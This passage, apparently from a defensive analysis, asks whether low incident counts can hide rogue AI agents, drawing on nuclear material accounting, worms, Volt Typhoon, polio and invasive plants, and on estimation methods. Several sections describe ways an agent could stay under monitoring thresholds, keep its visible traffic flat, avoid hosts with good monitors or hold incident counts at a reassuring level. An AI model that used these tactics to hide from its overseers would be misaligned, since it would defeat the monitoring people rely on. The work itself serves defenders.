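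Third, the theorem describes how much a patient sender can hide, but a growing population has to take more chips each month. An agent that started with one chip and doubled its use every two months would reach 3,000 chips, and an even chance of setting off the monthly alarm, after about 23 months. With a meter ten times as accurate, it would reach that even chance less than seven months sooner. So steady exponential growth can't stay below a fixed limit for long, but better meters give only a little extra warning.

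### Missing plutonium

Nuclear inspectors have faced this problem for decades. Countries that promise not to build nuclear weapons let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that nobody diverts material from their civilian plants. The agency distinguishes abrupt diversion, in which someone removes a dangerous amount at once, from protracted diversion, in which small removals add up to that amount over an accounting period.

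The IAEA calls the dangerous amount a significant quantity, which for plutonium is 8 kg. This is roughly the amount at which the possibility of making a bomb can't be excluded, allowing for losses during manufacture. The IAEA therefore based the figure on the harm the material could do, rather than on what its instruments could detect.

At the end of each period, inspectors calculate the material unaccounted for, or MUF:

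MUF = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock

In places that handle only separate, countable items, such as sealed fuel assemblies, MUF should be zero, and any other result needs an explanation. But in a reprocessing plant, which dissolves spent fuel to extract plutonium, some material sticks to pipes and some leaves with the waste, and every measurement has an error. Inspectors there expect a MUF other than zero and test whether it is larger than measurement error can explain. They also track the cumulative MUF over several periods. (Chips are countable items in this sense, but the hours of computing that they deliver are more like plutonium in solution.)

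The IAEA's expected measurement error for a plutonium reprocessing plant is 1%. At a large plant this is far more than a significant quantity, as the physicist Edwin Lyman argued in a critical review of the system. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, cites a calculation by Marvin Miller of MIT for the plant at Rokkasho in Japan, which was designed to process 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year. The smallest loss that accounting could be expected to detect was

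E = 3.29 × δ × A

where δ is the relative error and A is the plutonium that passes through between stocktakes. The factor 3.29 allows for a 95% chance of detection and a 5% chance of a false alarm. With a 1% error and one stocktake a year, E comes to 246 kg, or more than 30 significant quantities.

More frequent accounting would make abrupt diversion easier to detect. Miller's figures imply that about 7,500 kg of plutonium passes through the plant each year, or 144 kg a week. With weekly accounts, the same formula gives a detection limit of less than 5 kg, before allowing for errors in measuring the material still inside the plant. But a full stocktake takes about a week, so weekly accounts would require operators to estimate some of the stock while the plant is running.

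Weekly accounts are much less useful for detecting protracted diversion if their errors aren't independent. With independent weekly errors of 1%, the smallest detectable loss over a year would be about 34 kg, but if the same error recurs every week, it is still 246 kg. The IAEA's glossary notes that repeating a measurement reduces random error but not systematic error.

Statisticians have looked for the best combination of tests. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published a simulation study of a procedure meant to guard against "trickle" diversion by testing the latest period and the running total together. Burr and Hamada (2013), in *Revisiting Statistical Aspects of Nuclear Material Accounting*, compared annual cumulative tests with more frequent ones under both kinds of error. No procedure gives inspectors both the most sensitive and the fastest detection, according to *Sequential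 test procedures for near-real-time accountancy*.

Real plants have done worse than the formulas predict. By 1994, about 69 kg of plutonium was unaccounted for at a fuel factory in Tokai, Japan. The operator believed it was stuck inside the equipment, but its system for measuring such deposits had an uncertainty of about 15%, or 10 kg on that amount, so inspectors couldn't rule out the loss of a significant quantity. It took more than two years and $100 million to bring the unexplained amount below 10 kg by cleaning out and replacing equipment.

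In February 2005, an audit of the Sellafield nuclear site in Britain showed nearly 30 kg of plutonium unaccounted for. The Los Angeles Times' *Plant Can't Account for 66 Pounds of Plutonium* quotes the UK Atomic Energy Authority's assurance that the amount was within international standards and that there was no evidence of a real loss. The assurance may well have been right, but when the allowed error is larger than the amount that matters, a discrepancy within that error is weak evidence that nothing is missing.

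Sellafield also had a real loss. A pipe in its Thorp reprocessing plant leaked a solution containing 190 kg of plutonium, nearly 24 significant quantities, into another part of the building. The leak went unnoticed for eight months, even though the operator claimed to keep near-real-time accounts and nobody was trying to hide anything. The accounts did provide the first clue, at a time when several of the plant's safety instruments were not working.

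Lyman concludes that society shouldn't rely on such plants being safe from diversion. The GAO, the US government's auditor, had earlier warned that measurements at large plants might fail to detect significant diversions. The IAEA acknowledges in its own glossary that the chance of detection is low where stocks or throughput are very large. But it also uses cameras, seals and inspections, some of them at random times, which may catch diversions that the accounts miss. Its 1% standard also dates from the 1970s, so a modern plant may do better. Even a tenfold improvement, though, would only reduce the 246 kg to about 25 kg, which is still well above 8 kg.

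Lyman also describes how the IAEA once used a relaxed goal based on what its measurements could detect. Anyone monitoring AI computing could easily make the same mistake, because there is no accepted equivalent of the 8 kg. A defender who has not decided how much computing would be dangerous under a rogue AI's control will be tempted to set the goal at the smallest amount the meters can detect. If the dangerous amount turned out to be 300 chips, the alarm at 3,000 would offer hardly any protection.

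### Worms that keep their traffic flat

A monitor that looks for growth has a different weakness from one that looks for a total, because it can miss growth that leaves visible activity flat. *On Detecting Camouflaging Worm* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2006) studied a simulated worm that regulates how many of its copies are active, so that its visible traffic shows no upward trend while the number of infected machines grows.

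Yu and colleagues mixed the traffic of many such worms with real records of suspicious internet traffic. They then tried several detectors on the mixture, setting them all to similarly low false alarm rates.

| What the detector examined | Worms detected | Vulnerable machines infected by then |
|---|---|---|
| Average volume of traffic | 14% | 7.5% |
| Rising trend | 0% | Never detected |
| Variability of traffic | 48% | 14.4% |
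| Rhythm, with no examples of the worm | 96.4% | 4.4% |
| Rhythm, after training on examples | 99.3% | 2.8% |

The detector that looked for a rising trend failed completely, as one would expect, because the worm keeps its traffic flat. Keeping it flat requires repeated corrections, which produce a regular rise and fall that ordinary traffic lacks. The successful detectors looked for this pattern.

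The detectors broke the traffic record down into fast and slow cycles and calculated how evenly its variation was spread among them. This measure, spectral flatness, is the geometric mean of the cycles' strengths divided by their ordinary mean. Four cycles with a strength of 1 each give a flatness of 1. If one cycle has a strength of 3.7 and the other three have 0.1 each, the ordinary mean is still 1, but the flatness falls to about 0.25. Normal traffic averaged between 0.45 and 0.95, depending on the service, and the worm's traffic scored much lower. The detector that was not trained on examples took about 28 hours on average to raise the alarm, and the trained one took about 24.

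The experiment is encouraging because controlling a count leaves traces that a defender can look for in existing data. But Yu and colleagues designed both the worm and the detector, and the rhythm comes from the particular way their worm corrects itself. An agent that stayed quiet without keeping to a target would make no such corrections. Neither would a population in which a few noisy agents supply a constant count while others grow undetected.

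Defenders also can't assume that their existing tools allow for an opponent who adapts. Li, Sisodia and Stafford found in *On the Detection of Smart, Self-Propagating Internet Worms* that none of the detectors they studied systematically accounted for what a worm's author might do to avoid them. An agency with a flat incident count should therefore ask which of its monitors would still work if the agents knew about them.

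### Why larger holdings are harder to hide

An agent that avoids detection by one measure still leaves evidence elsewhere, and most of that evidence increases with its holdings. If each chip needs about a kilowatt, including cooling, 500 chips use as much electricity as roughly 400 American homes. At an assumed $2 per chip per hour, renting them costs about $730,000 a month, which the agent has to obtain and move through a bank or a cryptocurrency exchange. It also has to move data to and from the chips, and if it has customers or suppliers, some of them may wonder who they are dealing with.

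Dealing with people makes a growing operation especially hard to hide. If each person who deals with it has a 1% chance per month of becoming suspicious and reporting it, the chance of at least one report each month is about 10% with ten people and 63% with a hundred. A cautious agent could lower the 1%, but would struggle to grow without dealing with more people.

Combining separate sources of evidence also makes detection much more effective. In the original example, it took 36 months to have an even chance of detecting the agent with one meter. Adding together the results of four independent measures of the same quality would shorten that to nine months. It would also help with an uncertain baseline, since an electricity meter and payment records are unlikely to be wrong in the same direction for the same reason. The IAEA similarly supplements a country's own accounts with trade records,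 satellite images and information from other governments.

An agent could avoid some of this by spreading its work across many household devices, whose owners might never notice the extra electricity use. But even the two million devices in Anthropic's estimate would provide very little computing power.

Money is easier to hide than computing power because it can sit idle. An account holding $10 million needs no more electricity, staff or network traffic than one holding $10,000. Defenders are most likely to notice the money while the agent is earning it or when the agent starts to spend it. Once spending starts, the agent may be able to buy computing power faster than defenders who audit monthly can respond.

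## Comparing past cases in which a low level was real or misleading

A defender can use a detection limit to estimate how much activity could be hidden, but not how often a low count does hide something. The evidence on that comes from other fields, where people watched a low or steady count for years and later learned what had been happening. Four useful cases involve a computer worm, a group of state hackers, a virus and several thousand histories of introduced plants. Only the worm's count was a good indication of both what was happening at the time and what happened later.

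### Conficker, a worm that outlived its operators

Conficker appeared in November 2008 and spread through a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had just patched. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) followed it for almost six years. Each day, every infected machine tried to contact a new list of 250 web addresses. The operators could send the machines new instructions by registering any one of these addresses, so defenders had to block them all.

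In early 2009 a coalition of companies and researchers took over or blocked the addresses. It made two mistakes in March that let the operators update some of the machines. In April the operators used the updated machines to sell fake antivirus software to nearly a million people. But they had lost control of most of the botnet and eventually abandoned it.

Conficker had nobody directing it, so it came closer to the definition of a rogue population than any of the other cases, although it had no intelligence. It kept growing after its operators lost most of their machines, and infections peaked more than a year and a half later, around the end of 2010. Asghari and colleagues think the worm ran out of vulnerable computers.

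The coalition counted infections by directing the captured web addresses to its own servers, which logged every machine that contacted them. The log identified machines only by their internet addresses, which can change. A German customer typically got a new address every 24 hours, so one infected computer could look like seven in a week, while a Dutch customer might keep the same address for months. In 2009 the log recorded 223 million different addresses. Asghari and colleagues therefore counted the addresses that appeared in an average hour, which is too short a time for many of them to change. An hourly count misses every machine that is switched off during that hour, but if it always misses about the same share, it still gives the right rate of growth or decline.

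In all 62 countries analysed, infections rose, levelled off and then fell by a roughly constant percentage each year. The median country lost 37% of its infections a year, with rates ranging from 23% to more than 50%. After six years, nearly a million machines were still infected. Quarantine cleared 92% of Mirai infections in 14 days. Clearing the same share at the median rate would take more than five years.

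The Conficker worm persisted because most people neglected it. Several countries ran national campaigns to help people clean their computers, but infections fell no faster there than elsewhere. Two North American internet providers reported that some customers repeatedly ignored warnings and others were reinfected soon after removing the worm. So a population can last for years after defenders find it, even if no one is hiding it.

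The count is good evidence that Conficker was not secretly growing while the count fell, because each copy called the captured addresses automatically. But this depended on keeping the operators out, because if they had regained control, they could have made the machines call somewhere else, and the count would have fallen while the botnet survived. The count for China fell sharply near the end of 2010, and Asghari and colleagues suspect that many machines had moved to a newer kind of internet address that the servers couldn't detect.

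The abandoned machines were still a risk. In late 2014, about 15% of the addresses in GameoverZeus, a more dangerous botnet, also appeared in Conficker's log. This figure is uncertain because computers' addresses change, and matching the two logs day by day gives 6%. A computer that stays open to one intruder is often open to others, so a shrinking botnet can still provide machines for a growing one.

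### Volt Typhoon and its five-year footholds

Volt Typhoon is a hacking group that the United States and its allies attribute to the Chinese state. According to The Record's *US is still chasing down pieces of Chinese hacking operation*, the allies made its activities public in May 2023, after Microsoft analysts found it had targeted American telecommunications, transport and military systems.

*PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, a joint advisory published in February 2024 by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners, reports signs that the hacking group Volt Typhoon had kept access to some victims' networks for at least five years. Those intrusions must have begun by early 2019, about four years before the public heard of the group. A public count of Volt Typhoon attacks would have stayed at zero for those four years.

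These intruders were hiding on purpose, whereas Conficker's machines had been abandoned. They used real employees' accounts and software that was already installed. Once inside, they did very little, mostly returning now and then to check that their stolen passwords still worked. In one network they probably copied the password database from three servers over four years. The American agencies concluded with high confidence that the group was preparing to disrupt infrastructure in a crisis, because its targets and behaviour didn't fit ordinary spying. This is the clearest real example of a low-profile strategy, although the group accumulated access to networks rather than computing power or money.

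The agencies learned much of this by investigating break-ins at individual victims, with help from private companies. Publicity then brought in more cases. The Record's *NSA* quotes Kristina Walter, a US National Security Agency official, as saying in July 2025 that infrastructure owners had contacted the agencies after the advisory because they had found the group in their own systems. Such discoveries would raise the count of known victims even if the group had stopped breaking in.

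Walter also said of the campaign, "The good news is, they really failed." But by then the group had been using a second covert network for at least a year and a half. Black Lotus Labs, the research team of the large telecommunications company Lumen, had followed the network for three years when it made it public in October 2026 in *Silent Train* (2026). According to Help Net Security's *Volt Typhoon targeted enterprise control planes via ever-changing “Silent Train” relay network* (2026), the hackers began building Silent Train before the FBI disrupted their earlier network in December 2023, and used Silent Train more heavily afterwards. Lumen alerted hundreds of victims. DiMolfetta (2026), in *China’s ‘Volt Typhoon’ quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown*, cites unnamed sources who said the group's activity had also affected Energy Department facilities and utilities.

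Walter may well have been right about the footholds the agencies had found, and exposure forced the group to change its methods. But removing the known footholds was weak evidence about the group's overall access. A defender who counted only devices in the earlier network would have seen the count fall sharply while the operation continued elsewhere.

Counting infected devices, which worked for Conficker, would also have worked badly against Silent Train, because few devices stayed in the network long enough to be counted. The hackers built a temporary chain of hijacked devices for each session and took it apart afterwards. Sessions lasted about four hours on average and typically targeted one to five organisations each.

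Constant rebuilding eventually exposed the network. In *A breakthrough for the group on the trail of Chinese hackers*, an NPR interview by McLaughlin (2026), Michael Horka of Black Lotus Labs described long stretches of the search that felt like a wild goose chase before his team identified a repeating pattern in internet traffic. The simulated worm that kept its traffic flat had a similar weakness. Even so, nobody knows how much the team missed. The Vanguard USA's *Black Lotus Labs details Volt Typhoon's Silent Train network* (2026) quotes Horka's warning that the findings are not "a complete census of Volt Typhoon activity".

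These hackers also reacted to what defenders published. Black Lotus Labs described the hackers' earlier network in December 2023, and reported in *KV-botnet* that the part of it that searched for new targets then went silent for about fifteen days. Anyone who measured its activity then could have mistaken the pause for a lasting success for the defenders.

### Polio without paralysis

A count can be just as misleading when nobody is hiding. The World Health Organization declared Israel free of polio in 2002. Health services normally detect polio by investigating cases of sudden, limp paralysis, which occurs in about one in 200 infections. *Lessons learned from the 2009–2010 H1N1 outbreak* explains that Israel switched from a live oral vaccine to an inactivated one in 2004. The inactivated vaccine protects people from paralysis but gives weaker immunity in the gut, so vaccinated children could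 still catch the virus and pass it on.

In April 2013, laboratories found wild poliovirus in routine sewage samples from Beer Sheva and Rahat, two cities in southern Israel. *Vaccination uptake and income inequalities within a mass vaccination campaign* reports that by September 1 they had found it in 87 (40%) of 220 samples from 79 sites. Positive samples from central Israel showed that the virus was spreading across the country, but doctors recorded no cases of paralysis linked to the outbreak.

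Sewage revealed the virus because infected people shed it whether or not they fall ill. According to *Surveillance Systems to Track Progress Toward Global Polio Eradication*, genetic tests on virus from the sewage traced it to Pakistan and linked it closely to samples from Cairo's sewage in December 2012.

How much the absence of paralysis showed about the size of the Israeli outbreak depends on how many infections it takes to produce one detected case. *Environmental Surveillance for Poliovirus and Other Enteroviruses* gives an assumed figure of one case per 7,000 infections for that outbreak. At the usual rate of one in 200, an outbreak of 600 infections would have a 5% chance of producing no paralysis. At one in 7,000, an outbreak 35 times larger, with about 21,000 infections, would have the same chance.

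In this case, the defenders themselves had lowered the visible fraction. The vaccine was still worth having because it prevented paralysis, but it did not fully stop the spread, and paralysis was what usually revealed an outbreak. Similarly, if companies became better at blocking rogue agents' attacks but did not remove the agents, successful attacks could stay flat or fall while the number of agents grew.

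Officials could also see from the sewage tests whether their response was working. Israel's health ministry added an oral vaccine to stop transmission. Officials extended sampling to sites serving as much as 80% of the population and tested them weekly instead of monthly. By August 2014 all sites were consistently negative, and in April 2015 the World Health Organization again certified the country as free of polio. The paralysis count couldn't have shown this progress, since it was zero throughout.

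Sewage monitoring also has gaps. According to *Emergence of genetically linked vaccine-originated poliovirus type 2*, Israel's routine system had 15 sites in 2022, covering about half the population. Paralysis cases remain useful for detection. In December 2024 an unvaccinated teenager in Jerusalem developed paralysis, and investigators could not find the source among the patient's contacts. *Early detection of a circulating pre-vaccine-derived poliovirus type 1 (pre-VDPV1) variant* describes how they then used sewage monitoring to look for unnoticed spread.

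### Plants that stay scarce for decades

Some introduced plants occupy a small area for decades and then spread rapidly. Ecologists call the initial period a lag phase. *Invading plants remain undetected in a lag phase* (Robeck, Essl and colleagues, 2024) analysed 5,711 histories, each of one species in one of nine regions, and found a lag in 35% of them, lasting 40 years on average. The longest was that of the sycamore maple, which botanists first recorded in the United Kingdom in 1613 and which began to expand 320 years later.

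The data came from dated specimens in plant collections. A plant can seem to spread simply because more people are collecting, so Robeck and colleagues corrected for the total number of alien plants that botanists collected each year. After this correction, lags were less common than earlier studies had suggested. Those studies had often relied on running totals of specimens, which probably exaggerated how common lags were.

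Robeck and colleagues favour the explanation that many plants first arrive somewhere with an unsuitable climate and spread once their seeds reach a better one. Among 553 species with enough records to compare, 81% grew in a significantly different climate after the lag. On average, 44% of the later records came from conditions outside the plant's earlier range.

Any plant might reach new climates as it spreads, so Robeck and colleagues also examined plants that had never had a lag. They divided these plants' records into an earlier and a later part and found significantly smaller climate differences between the two than for plants with a real lag. This supports the climate explanation, but they accept that uneven sampling or changes in the conditions a plant tolerates could also have played a part.

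Whether a plant species had a lag depended largely on the region. Of 1,292 species established in more than one region, 58% had a lag in some regions but not in others, 12% had one in every region, and 30% had none.

Early counts of these plants were probably roughly right, since the plants really were uncommon, but it was a mistake to expect them to stay that way. In the SIS model, a population can stay at a genuine equilibrium until its copying rate or its supply of usable hosts rises. For rogue agents, this might happen when someone publishes a capable model small enough to run on household devices, and even a perfect count of agents would not predict that.

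A long quiet period also makes people pay less attention. Mohsen Mesgaran, the study's senior author, told UC Davis, "The longer it is dormant, we're more likely to ignore it."

The chance that a scarce plant will later spread could be well below 35%, though, because the study included only plants that had established themselves in the wild and left at least 15 records. As an invented example, suppose botanists recorded 1,000 introduced species, of which 200 met these conditions and 800 stayed rare or died out. If 35% of the 200 had a lag, then 70 species were scarce at first and later spread. Together with the 800, that makes 870 species that were scarce at first, of which only about 8% later spread.

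### What each count depended on

The low counts differ in what had to happen before anyone recorded a case:

| What people counted | What put a case in the count | What could lower the count without reducing the population | Was the low count right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines calling Conficker's captured addresses | An automatic call from each copy | The operators regaining control | Yes |
| Known Volt Typhoon intrusions | Someone noticing the hackers | More careful hackers | No |
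| Paralysis from polio in Israel | An infection causing paralysis | Vaccination | No |
| Specimens of an introduced plant | A botanist collecting one | Less collecting | Yes, but it was a poor forecast |

The counts of Conficker copies and of plants were fair guides to the populations at the time because they depended little on what the worm's operators or the plants did. Conficker's copies called in whether or not anyone was using them to attack, and plants cannot move to avoid being counted. The number of known Volt Typhoon intrusions was a poor guide because it depended on how careful the hackers were.

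Polio complicates this rule because vaccination changed what an infection did to the patient, and the virus had not changed its behaviour to avoid doctors. A better rule is to trust a count only when each member of the population produces the counted events at a steady rate that neither the population nor its opponents can change. A defender can therefore have good reason to doubt a count of rogue agents' attacks without first deciding whether the agents would hide.

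The agency's count of 100 attacks a week has the same weakness as the counts of intrusions and paralysis, because it records harm that someone noticed. An agent can exist without attacking anyone, and better defences can stop its attacks from succeeding. A count like Conficker's would have to record something that every agent must do to keep running. All agents use computing power, for example, but rented computing power doesn't stand out.

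In both misleading cases, watching the original count for longer would have helped little. Israel learned about its outbreak from sewage, and Lumen found Silent Train in internet traffic. This fits the earlier calculation, in which a defender learned more from one new kind of search than from a year of flat counts.

### Arguing from cases that came to light

We know about these four cases because someone eventually discovered what was happening. The list can't include hidden populations that nobody has found, so it can't show how often hiding succeeds. Using it to conclude that hidden populations are always found eventually would also be circular.

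Discovered cases are likely to be the careless ones, too. Suppose that 100 hidden operations start at the same time. Fifty are sloppy, and defenders have a 50% chance of finding each of them in any year. The other fifty are careful, and the chance is 5%. After five years:

| | Sloppy | Careful |
|---|---|---|
| Found | 48 | 11 |
| Still hidden | 2 | 39 |

Half of the groups are careful, and the average time to discovery for all the operations will be 11 years. A historian who studied only the 59 discovered operations would conclude that four-fifths of such groups are sloppy and that defenders usually find them in about two years. The same bias may affect what we know about Volt Typhoon. In explaining how the campaign had failed, Walter suggested that the Chinese companies involved may have been "overly sloppy". If so, the footholds that defenders found in those years are weaker evidence of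 what a more careful group could have kept.

There is also a bias in the other direction, because people rarely write studies of quiet records that hid nothing. The calm that Earl Warren found ominous in 1942 was real, but people remember it mainly because of the internment that followed. Thousands of security teams have quiet years because nobody has broken in. Two of the four low counts here concealed something much larger, but that is no reason to think that half of all low counts do. Nobody knows how the two biases compare in size, so a defender can't use these cases to set the starting probability for Bayes' rule.

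The past cases mainly show what is possible. Human intruders with a patient sponsor can stay in defended networks for five years, as Volt Typhoon did, and a virus can spread across a country that is watching for it without causing any recorded cases. This refutes the argument that a serious hidden presence would surely have been noticed by now. The cases give much less support to the claim that a rogue AI population is hidden today, because Volt Typhoon had human staff and a state behind it, and no known AI agent has kept itself running for months without support.

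None of the cases involves an opponent that adapts to the conclusions defenders draw. Conficker's abandoned copies could only follow their program, and viruses and plants evolve but have no awareness of being counted. Volt Typhoon came closest. It changed networks, and part of its operation went quiet after a public report, but there is no sign that it tried to keep the number of recorded attacks at a reassuring level. A capable AI agent could read the same reports as the agency and work out that a steady 100 incidents a week would lead to a smaller budget. These cases don't show how well it could act on that knowledge.

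## Measuring the part of the population that is not seen

A defender who distrusts the incident count can try to measure how much it misses. Ecologists, tax authorities and software testers all estimate what they have failed to find, and their methods also work for rogue agents, up to a point. The easiest method requires only two lists of agents and a careful comparison of them.

### Comparing two independent searches

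Suppose two teams look for rogue agents in the same week without sharing leads. One finds 200 and the other finds 150, and 60 agents appear on both lists. The second team therefore found 60 of the first team's 200 agents, or 30%. If it is equally good at finding all the others, its 150 finds are also 30% of the total, which makes the total 500. In symbols:

N = n₁n₂/m

Here n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the two lists and m is the overlap. Together the teams found 290 different agents, so 210 remain unseen. For lists of this size, chance alone could put the estimate off by about 80 in either direction.

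Ecologists call this capture–recapture, because they catch some animals, mark them, release them and see how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. The method works only if the animals are released. If one team shuts down every agent it finds, the other team can't find those agents again, so both teams have to finish their lists before anyone removes an agent. This means knowingly leaving some agents running for a while.

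If there were also 5,000 agents that neither team could detect, the lists and the overlap would stay the same, so the estimate would still be 500, although the true total would be 5,500. A milder version of this problem arises when both teams easily find the same agents, for example because both rely on complaints from victims. The overlap is then too large and the estimate too low. A defender should usually treat the estimate as a lower bound and choose searches that use different evidence, such as payment records and network traffic.

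The estimate can also be too high. This happens if the teams divide the work, with one searching homes and the other data centres, because they will then rarely find the same agent. It also happens if investigators don't realise that both teams have found the same agent. If they missed half of the 60 matches, the estimate would double to 1,000. Agents that change their names and addresses make such mistakes likely.

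An incident in 2026 shows how misleading names and addresses can be. Between May 24 and July 2, agents in an OpenAI evaluation wrote thousands of pages on a public wiki for German-speaking software developers. Like the agents that attacked Hugging Face, they were not rogue in the strict sense. In *The Mechanics of a Swarm*, Lütje (2026) tried to work out from the outside how many agents were involved. The archive held 14,591 edits from 14,277 internet addresses and 3,103 user names.

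Lütje got a better figure from an accident of the test's design. The test environment gave each run a random calendar date, and many agents put their date in their user name. After some cleaning, the archive contained 332 of the 365 possible dates. If n runs each draw a date at random, the expected number of different dates is

D = 365 × (1 − (364/365)ⁿ)

Setting D to 332 gives about 876 runs, with a 95% interval of roughly 780 to 1,000. The method resembles capture–recapture in that it estimates the total from how often dates repeat. Lütje's other reconstructions range from 800 to 1,400 runs. The estimate would be too low if some dates were more likely than others, and it does not count runs that left no usable date. Even so, counting user names would probably have overstated the number of runs by a factor of two to four, and counting addresses would have been far worse.

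A related calculation estimates the chance that the next incident will be of a kind defenders have never seen. *An Upper Bound on the Probability* (2026) applies it to software bugs. Testers divide the number of bugs they have met exactly once by the total number of encounters. On average, the result equals or slightly exceeds the chance that the next encounter involves a new bug. If 15 of an agency's 500 incidents were the only ones of their kind, the chance that the next would be of a new kind is about 3%.

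That chance can fall slowly. In data from 5,001 sessions with AI agents, *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) found that the true probability of an unseen kind of failure started at around 15% and gradually dropped below 10%. Rogue agents pose a worse problem, because the calculation covers only things that defenders can run into. An agent that never causes an incident has no chance of causing the next one, so it doesn't affect the 3%.

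### Planting test agents

Defenders can also measure the visible fraction by hiding some agents themselves. Suppose an agency plants 50 harmless test agents without telling its searchers, and they find 40. Their sensitivity, the share of agents present that they find, is about 80%. If they also find 100 real agents in the same search, the estimated total number of real agents is 100/0.8, or 125. With only 50 tests, the true sensitivity could plausibly be from 66% to 90%, which puts that total between about 110 and 150.

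This estimate is valid only if the real agents are as hard to find as the test agents. Suppose there are 100 ordinary agents, which the searchers find 80% of the time, and 400 careful ones, which they find 5% of the time. The searchers would find 80 of the first group and 20 of the second. If the test agents were as easy to find as the ordinary ones, the searchers would again estimate a total of 125 from 100 finds, when the true total is 500. This error is more likely because test designers will be tempted to copy agents that someone has already caught.

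*Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) describes a small test of this type. Its detector searches company computers for AI agents that employees run without permission. With ordinary user rights, it caught all 12 test agents in most of their runs. Twelve agents are too few to establish a low miss rate, since a detector that misses 22% of such agents would still have a 5% chance of catching all 12.

One test agent worked only intermittently. The detector caught it in three of five runs with ordinary user rights and in none with administrator rights. The difference came from how the agent's and the detector's regular schedules happened to line up, not from the extra rights. Scanning at random times would at least keep the detector from missing the same agent every time.

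For agents that used any of four AI providers, the network evidence alone was too weak to count as a detection. The detector caught these agents only because they also ran commands on the computer. The same detector would have scored lower on a test set with quieter agents.

An agency could learn more by planting agents at several levels of difficulty and reporting the share found at each level. If searchers found 95% of the noisy agents and 20% of the quietest, a single detection rate would clearly not fit the whole population. The agency could also ask a separate team, perhaps helped by a capable AI model, to make the hardest agents as difficult to find as possible. The result would still depend on that team's skill, but it would come closer to the detection rate for rogue agents that try to stay hidden.

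### Inspecting hosts at random

Defenders mostly search where they expect to find something, and a careful agent can avoid those places. Random inspection avoids this problem. An agency picks hosts at random from a complete list and examines each one thoroughly, whether or not it looks suspicious.

Suppose an agency inspects 3,000 hosts and finds no rogue agents. If a share p of all hosts held an agent, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.1%. The agency can therefore be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.1% of hosts hold an agent. Dividing three by the number of clean inspections gives roughly the same limit. If inspectors recognise only half of the agents they examine, the limit doubles to about 0.2%. Planting test agents among the 3,000 hosts would show what share the inspectors recognise.

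In a country with 20 million hosts, a limit of 0.1% still allows for up to 20,000 agents, twice the population in the SIS example. Lowering the limit to 100 agents would take 600,000 clean inspections.

Random inspection is much better than adding up meter readings at finding a large holding of computing power. In the earlier example of a group of cloud companies, a rogue agent was using 500 of 100,000 chips, and meter readings took 36 months to give an even chance of detecting it. If inspectors examined 600 chips at random, they would have a 95% chance of picking at least one of the agent's. If they recognised the agent's work only half the time, they would need to examine about 1,200 chips for the same chance of detecting it. Inspection can also find chips the agent pays to rent, which meter readings could never reveal. However, inspectors would have to look closely at what customers are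 running, and a disguised agent might resemble any other customer.

False alarms become a problem when agents are rare. If inspectors wrongly flagged one clean host in 1,000, they would flag about three clean hosts in a sample of 3,000. If 0.01% of hosts held an agent, the same sample would contain an average of 0.3 hosts with one, so about nine in ten alarms would be false. Inspectors therefore need to do a slower second examination of each flagged host before including it in any estimate.

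The most serious weakness is that the list of hosts may leave out household devices, servers in countries that do not cooperate and computers whose owners refuse to take part. If a tenth of all hosts are missing, the whole population could be running on that tenth, and no number of inspections of listed hosts would reveal it.

### Estimating evasion and detection together

Tax authorities face a similar problem, since some people hide income and auditors find only part of it. The economist Jonathan Feinstein wrote about estimating violations and their detection together in *Detection Controlled Estimation* (1990). He applied the approach to American tax audits from 1982 and 1985 in *An Econometric Analysis of Income Tax Evasion and Its Detection* (1991).

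The first of his two equations describes how much a taxpayer hides:

Y₁ = X₁β₁ + ε₁, counted as zero if it comes out negative

X₁ contains facts about the taxpayer, such as income or owning a business. The numbers in β₁ give the effect of each fact, and ε₁ covers everything the data leave out. The second equation describes the share of the hidden income that the examiner finds:

Y₂ = X₂β₂ + ε₂, kept between 0 and 1

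X₂ describes the audit, including which examiner carried it out. The audit records only the product, Y₁ × Y₂, so a clean audit can mean that the taxpayer was honest or that the examiner missed everything. Feinstein chose the values that made the full set of recorded results most likely.

The two parts of that product are hard to separate. As with an incident count, widespread evasion and poor detection can produce the same records as rare evasion and good detection, and Feinstein shows that in the worst case an analyst cannot distinguish the two from the data. To separate them, an analyst needs something that affects detection but not evasion. The identity of the examiner is a good candidate, as long as taxpayers don't choose their own. Feinstein also assumed that examiners never record evasion that did not happen, and that the unexplained parts of both equations follow a bell curve.

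An agency could apply the same reasoning to its analysts. Suppose it assigns hosts to two analysts at random, and one finds agents on 8 of every 1,000 hosts while the other finds them on 4. Because random assignment gives both analysts about the same share of infected hosts, the first must be about twice as good at finding them. But the true rate could be 8 per 1,000 if the better analyst catches everything, or 20 per 1,000 if that analyst catches 40%. If a test with planted agents shows that the better analyst catches 80%, the true rate is 10 per 1,000. Feinstein similarly suggests finding the best examiners and calibrating the others against them.

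Feinstein estimated that examiners found about half of all evasion. He put the income tax gap for 1987 at $83.7 billion, close to the $84.9 billion that the US tax authority, the IRS, had reached by a different method. This agreement is good evidence that his overall estimate was about right. But his model also implied that false deductions were slightly harder to detect than hidden income. Experts believed the opposite, because deductions leave a paper trail. Feinstein called this result "somewhat troubling" and warned readers to be more careful with the absolute detection rates than with comparisons between examiners.

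Rogue agents could easily break the central assumption by avoiding hosts with good monitors. Suppose good monitors catch 80% of agents and poor ones catch 10%, and that agents occupy 1.25 of every 1,000 well-monitored hosts and 10 of every 1,000 poorly monitored ones. Both kinds of monitor would report one agent per 1,000 hosts. An analyst who assumed that agents were spread evenly would conclude that the monitors were equally good. Moving monitors between hosts at random, without warning, would expose the mistake, at least until the agents moved in response.

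### Re-examining old records

The IRS based most of its own estimate on a 1976 study in which examiners rechecked certain tax returns using records that ordinary auditors did not have. The examiners found considerable evasion that the first audit had missed. The IRS used these results and some special studies to set multipliers for what later audits found, ranging from 1.0 to 3.28 depending on the type of income or deduction.

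EleutherAI, whose model of monitoring and evasion inside AI companies produced the earlier figures on recorded misbehaviour, proposes a systematic version of this for AI models. Developers would preserve their old models and old audits, then test every model with every audit. This adds dates to EleutherAI's formula for the share of misbehaviour that monitors observe:

O(t, t′) = m(t′) / (m(t′) + e(t))

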